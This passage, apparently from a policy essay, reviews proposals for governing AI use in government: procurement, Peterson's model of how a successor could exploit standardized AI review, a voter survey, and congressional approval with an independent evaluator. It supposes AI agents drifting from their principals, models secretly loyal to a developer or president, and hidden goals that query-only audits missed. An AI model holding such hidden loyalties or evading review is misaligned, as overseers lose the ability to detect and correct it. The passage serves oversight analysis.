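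Goodwin and Salem (2026) object in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that a company's resolve, not a law, had prevented these uses. They argue that policy is moving into procurement contracts, which lack the public notice and comment that rulemaking requires. When a cabinet secretary and a company executive negotiate a contract, the groups that Congress wanted to favour also have no procedure for taking part.

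A developer's power depends on its competitors. Its refusal changes little if another company will supply an equally good model without the restriction. Dillingham and colleagues report that the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI developers in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. But replacing a model can take time. Claude also runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that agencies already use, and the government gave itself six months to phase it out. The executive also has leverage over developers through contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust enforcement. Dillingham and colleagues fear that a company could bias its models towards what the executive wants without being asked.

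### Drift, obedience and reliable control

AI agents might drift from every principal if their training gave them goals that neither the government nor the developer intended. They might instead obey the executive so reliably that Congress and the courts lose a check they have always had. The law protects human officials who refuse an illegal order, and those who obey one may fear prosecution under a later president. Lawfare warns that AI systems would by default have none of these reasons to resist, and could act too fast for a court to intervene.

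Addressing one of these fears can make another worse. Training a system to follow its operator more closely reduces drift, but makes the operator more powerful. A system that refuses some orders protects against abuse, but somebody has to decide which orders it should refuse, and its refusals may be mistaken.

Whether replacing staff with an obedient AI system hurts Congress depends on what the staff would have drafted. Suppose the law calls for a soot limit of 0.4, but the president and the agency's head want 0.7. The head would accept a limit up to 0.2 away from that rather than overrule the staff. If the staff want 0.3, they can draft 0.5 and the head will accept it. An obedient AI system would draft 0.7, which is much further from the law. But if the staff want 0.9, they will draft 0.9, and Congress would be better off with the AI system.

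In the optimistic view, reliable AI agents would give elected governments more control over the bureaucracy. When voters choose a government that wants a different policy, they could get that policy without years of delay or quiet resistance from officials. Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI can continue what Weber saw as bureaucracy's purpose of making government predictable and open to inspection. They set three conditions: clear lines of human accountability, staff who can verify that the systems work, and no use of AI where it would damage the agency's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability.

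In their third condition, they concede much of the case for caution. They accept that officials' differing moral views help an agency question instructions and resist extreme policies, and that replacing many officials with similar AI systems could weaken this. The hopeful case is also incomplete until it specifies whose control AI would strengthen, because a system that reliably follows the president may not serve the Congress that passed the law, as one that reliably follows the law would.

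### When a later government inherits the review process

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models how one safeguard, making AI decisions pass a standard review that leaves a record, could backfire when power changes hands. Like deck-stacking, the review is a procedure that one government creates and its successors inherit. Peterson calls the boundary between decisions that pass and those that trigger a challenge the "alignment surface".

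In the model, a successor who wants to weaken democratic checks can try open abuse, which succeeds with probability *F*₀, or look for harmful actions that still pass review. The chance of success by the second route is 1 − e^(−*μ*), where *μ* = *μ*₀ + *ηxs*. Here *x* is how widely the government uses AI review, *s* is how standardized the review is, and *η* is smaller when safeguards are stronger. The term *μ*₀ covers weaknesses that would exist without a standardized process. The total risk is

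*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)e^(−*μ*).

Standardization makes open abuse easier to detect, so it lowers *F*₀, but by less and less. It also makes the review's verdicts more predictable, which raises *μ*. Suppose *μ*₀ is zero, *F*₀ is 0.4(1 − *s*)², and *ηx* is 0.1 when the government uses AI narrowly and 0.4 when it uses AI widely. The total risk under such a successor is then:

| Standardization, *s* | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Total risk with narrow use | Total risk with wide use |
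|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 10% | 28% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 33% |

When a system is widely used, standardization starts to increase the risk soon after the halfway point. Governments may go past that point anyway, because human reviewers cannot handle all the borderline cases once a system covers most of an agency's work. Peterson also shows that a temporary push for efficiency can do lasting damage. A later government that wants to repair the process will stop when further changes no longer seem worth making, which may leave the risk higher than it was before the push.

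In Peterson's model, records that help outside overseers always reduce the risk, and only the predictability that helps insiders raises it, so Peterson does not recommend less record-keeping. As safeguards, Peterson suggests limiting how often political leaders can submit proposals for review, separating the reviewers from those who carry out the policy, and reversing abuses quickly.

The paper offers no data, and its main result assumes that clearer rules do not shrink the grey area between legal and illegal actions too quickly. If they shrink it fast enough, standardization can keep lowering the risk. Human procedures can also be learned, as Peterson acknowledges, but an official who tires of helping can leak or refuse. The model predicts that after a change of government, agencies with more automated review will have a larger share of major actions that opponents contest but that still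 pass. Researchers could test this fairly by comparing agencies that face the same courts, because courts that had become more lenient could produce the same pattern.

### What citizens think they have lost

Wuttke and colleagues tested how voters, the ultimate principals, react to delegation to AI. They showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom three descriptions each, covering tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Each description was randomly chosen to present human officials, AI with its advantages, or AI with its advantages and one of three risks. The risks were that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not effectively challenge AI's decisions, and that nobody could properly assess how it made them.

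| Description | Average sense of lost control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and difficulty of challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and dependence | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and difficulty of assessment | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits of AI raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, even though they also felt less in control. Reading about any of the risks reduced trust below its level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

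The first comparison is more informative because it shows that people felt some loss of control even when AI was described favourably. The larger effects are harder to interpret. No participant read a warning that human officials can be hard to challenge or assess, so the experiment cannot separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of unaccountable government. It also measures how much control people feel they have, which may differ from how much voters actually have. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually fail because early efficiency gains lead to wider use, which makes people more aware of the risks. Confirming this would take years of surveys.

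### Approval before use, and an evaluator outside the executive

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress ban AI by default in the areas of government most open to abuse, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence. To use a system there, the president would send Congress a detailed description of it, with test results and safeguards, and Congress would have to pass a law allowing it. Narrow systems and testing would have standing approval. O'Keefe compares this to Senate confirmation of agency heads, because a system that does a whole department's work may matter as much as the department's head.

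The proposal changes what happens if Congress does nothing. At present, a president can deploy a system and veto a law against it, and 34 senators can sustain the veto. Under the proposal, the system would stay out of use until Congress approves it, and 41 senators could block it by refusing to end debate. This is strong protection against abuse, but it could stop useful systems that most members support. O'Keefe admits that giving more work to a gridlocked Congress is the most compelling objection, and replies that the alternative is to trust the executive to limit itself. Congress would first have to enact the ban, probably over a president's objections.

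Another weakness of approval is that a later president inherits the approved system. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates, limits on who may use a system and for what, and a list of permitted changes. These would help if someone checked that the system in use was still the one Congress had approved.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create its own technical team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. The executive branch's evaluators have good reason to check whether a model is secretly loyal to its developer or a foreign government, but less reason to check whether it is secretly loyal to the president. O'Keefe proposes a similar office with separate majority and minority staff, so that each party has experts it trusts. Congress would have to protect the office's budget and leadership, as recent disputes over the GAO and the Library of Congress show.

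Such an office would make approval more useful. Suppose a sound system is worth 10 to Congress, one with a hidden loyalty is worth −1,000, and one system in 50 has such a loyalty. Without a test, the expected value of approving a system is −10.2, so Congress should reject them all. If an evaluator catches 80 per cent of the bad systems and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound ones, approving every system that passes has an expected value of 5.3 per system proposed.

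Whether this works depends on how much access the evaluator has. If it catches only 20 per cent of the bad systems, approving whatever passes is worth −6.7, so Congress should go back to rejecting everything. Until Congress acts, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to test the commercial models that officials use. But most outside auditors can only query a model, which was not enough to find the hidden goal in the experiment Dillingham and colleagues describe. A law creating the office would also have to give it access to the models' weights and training data.
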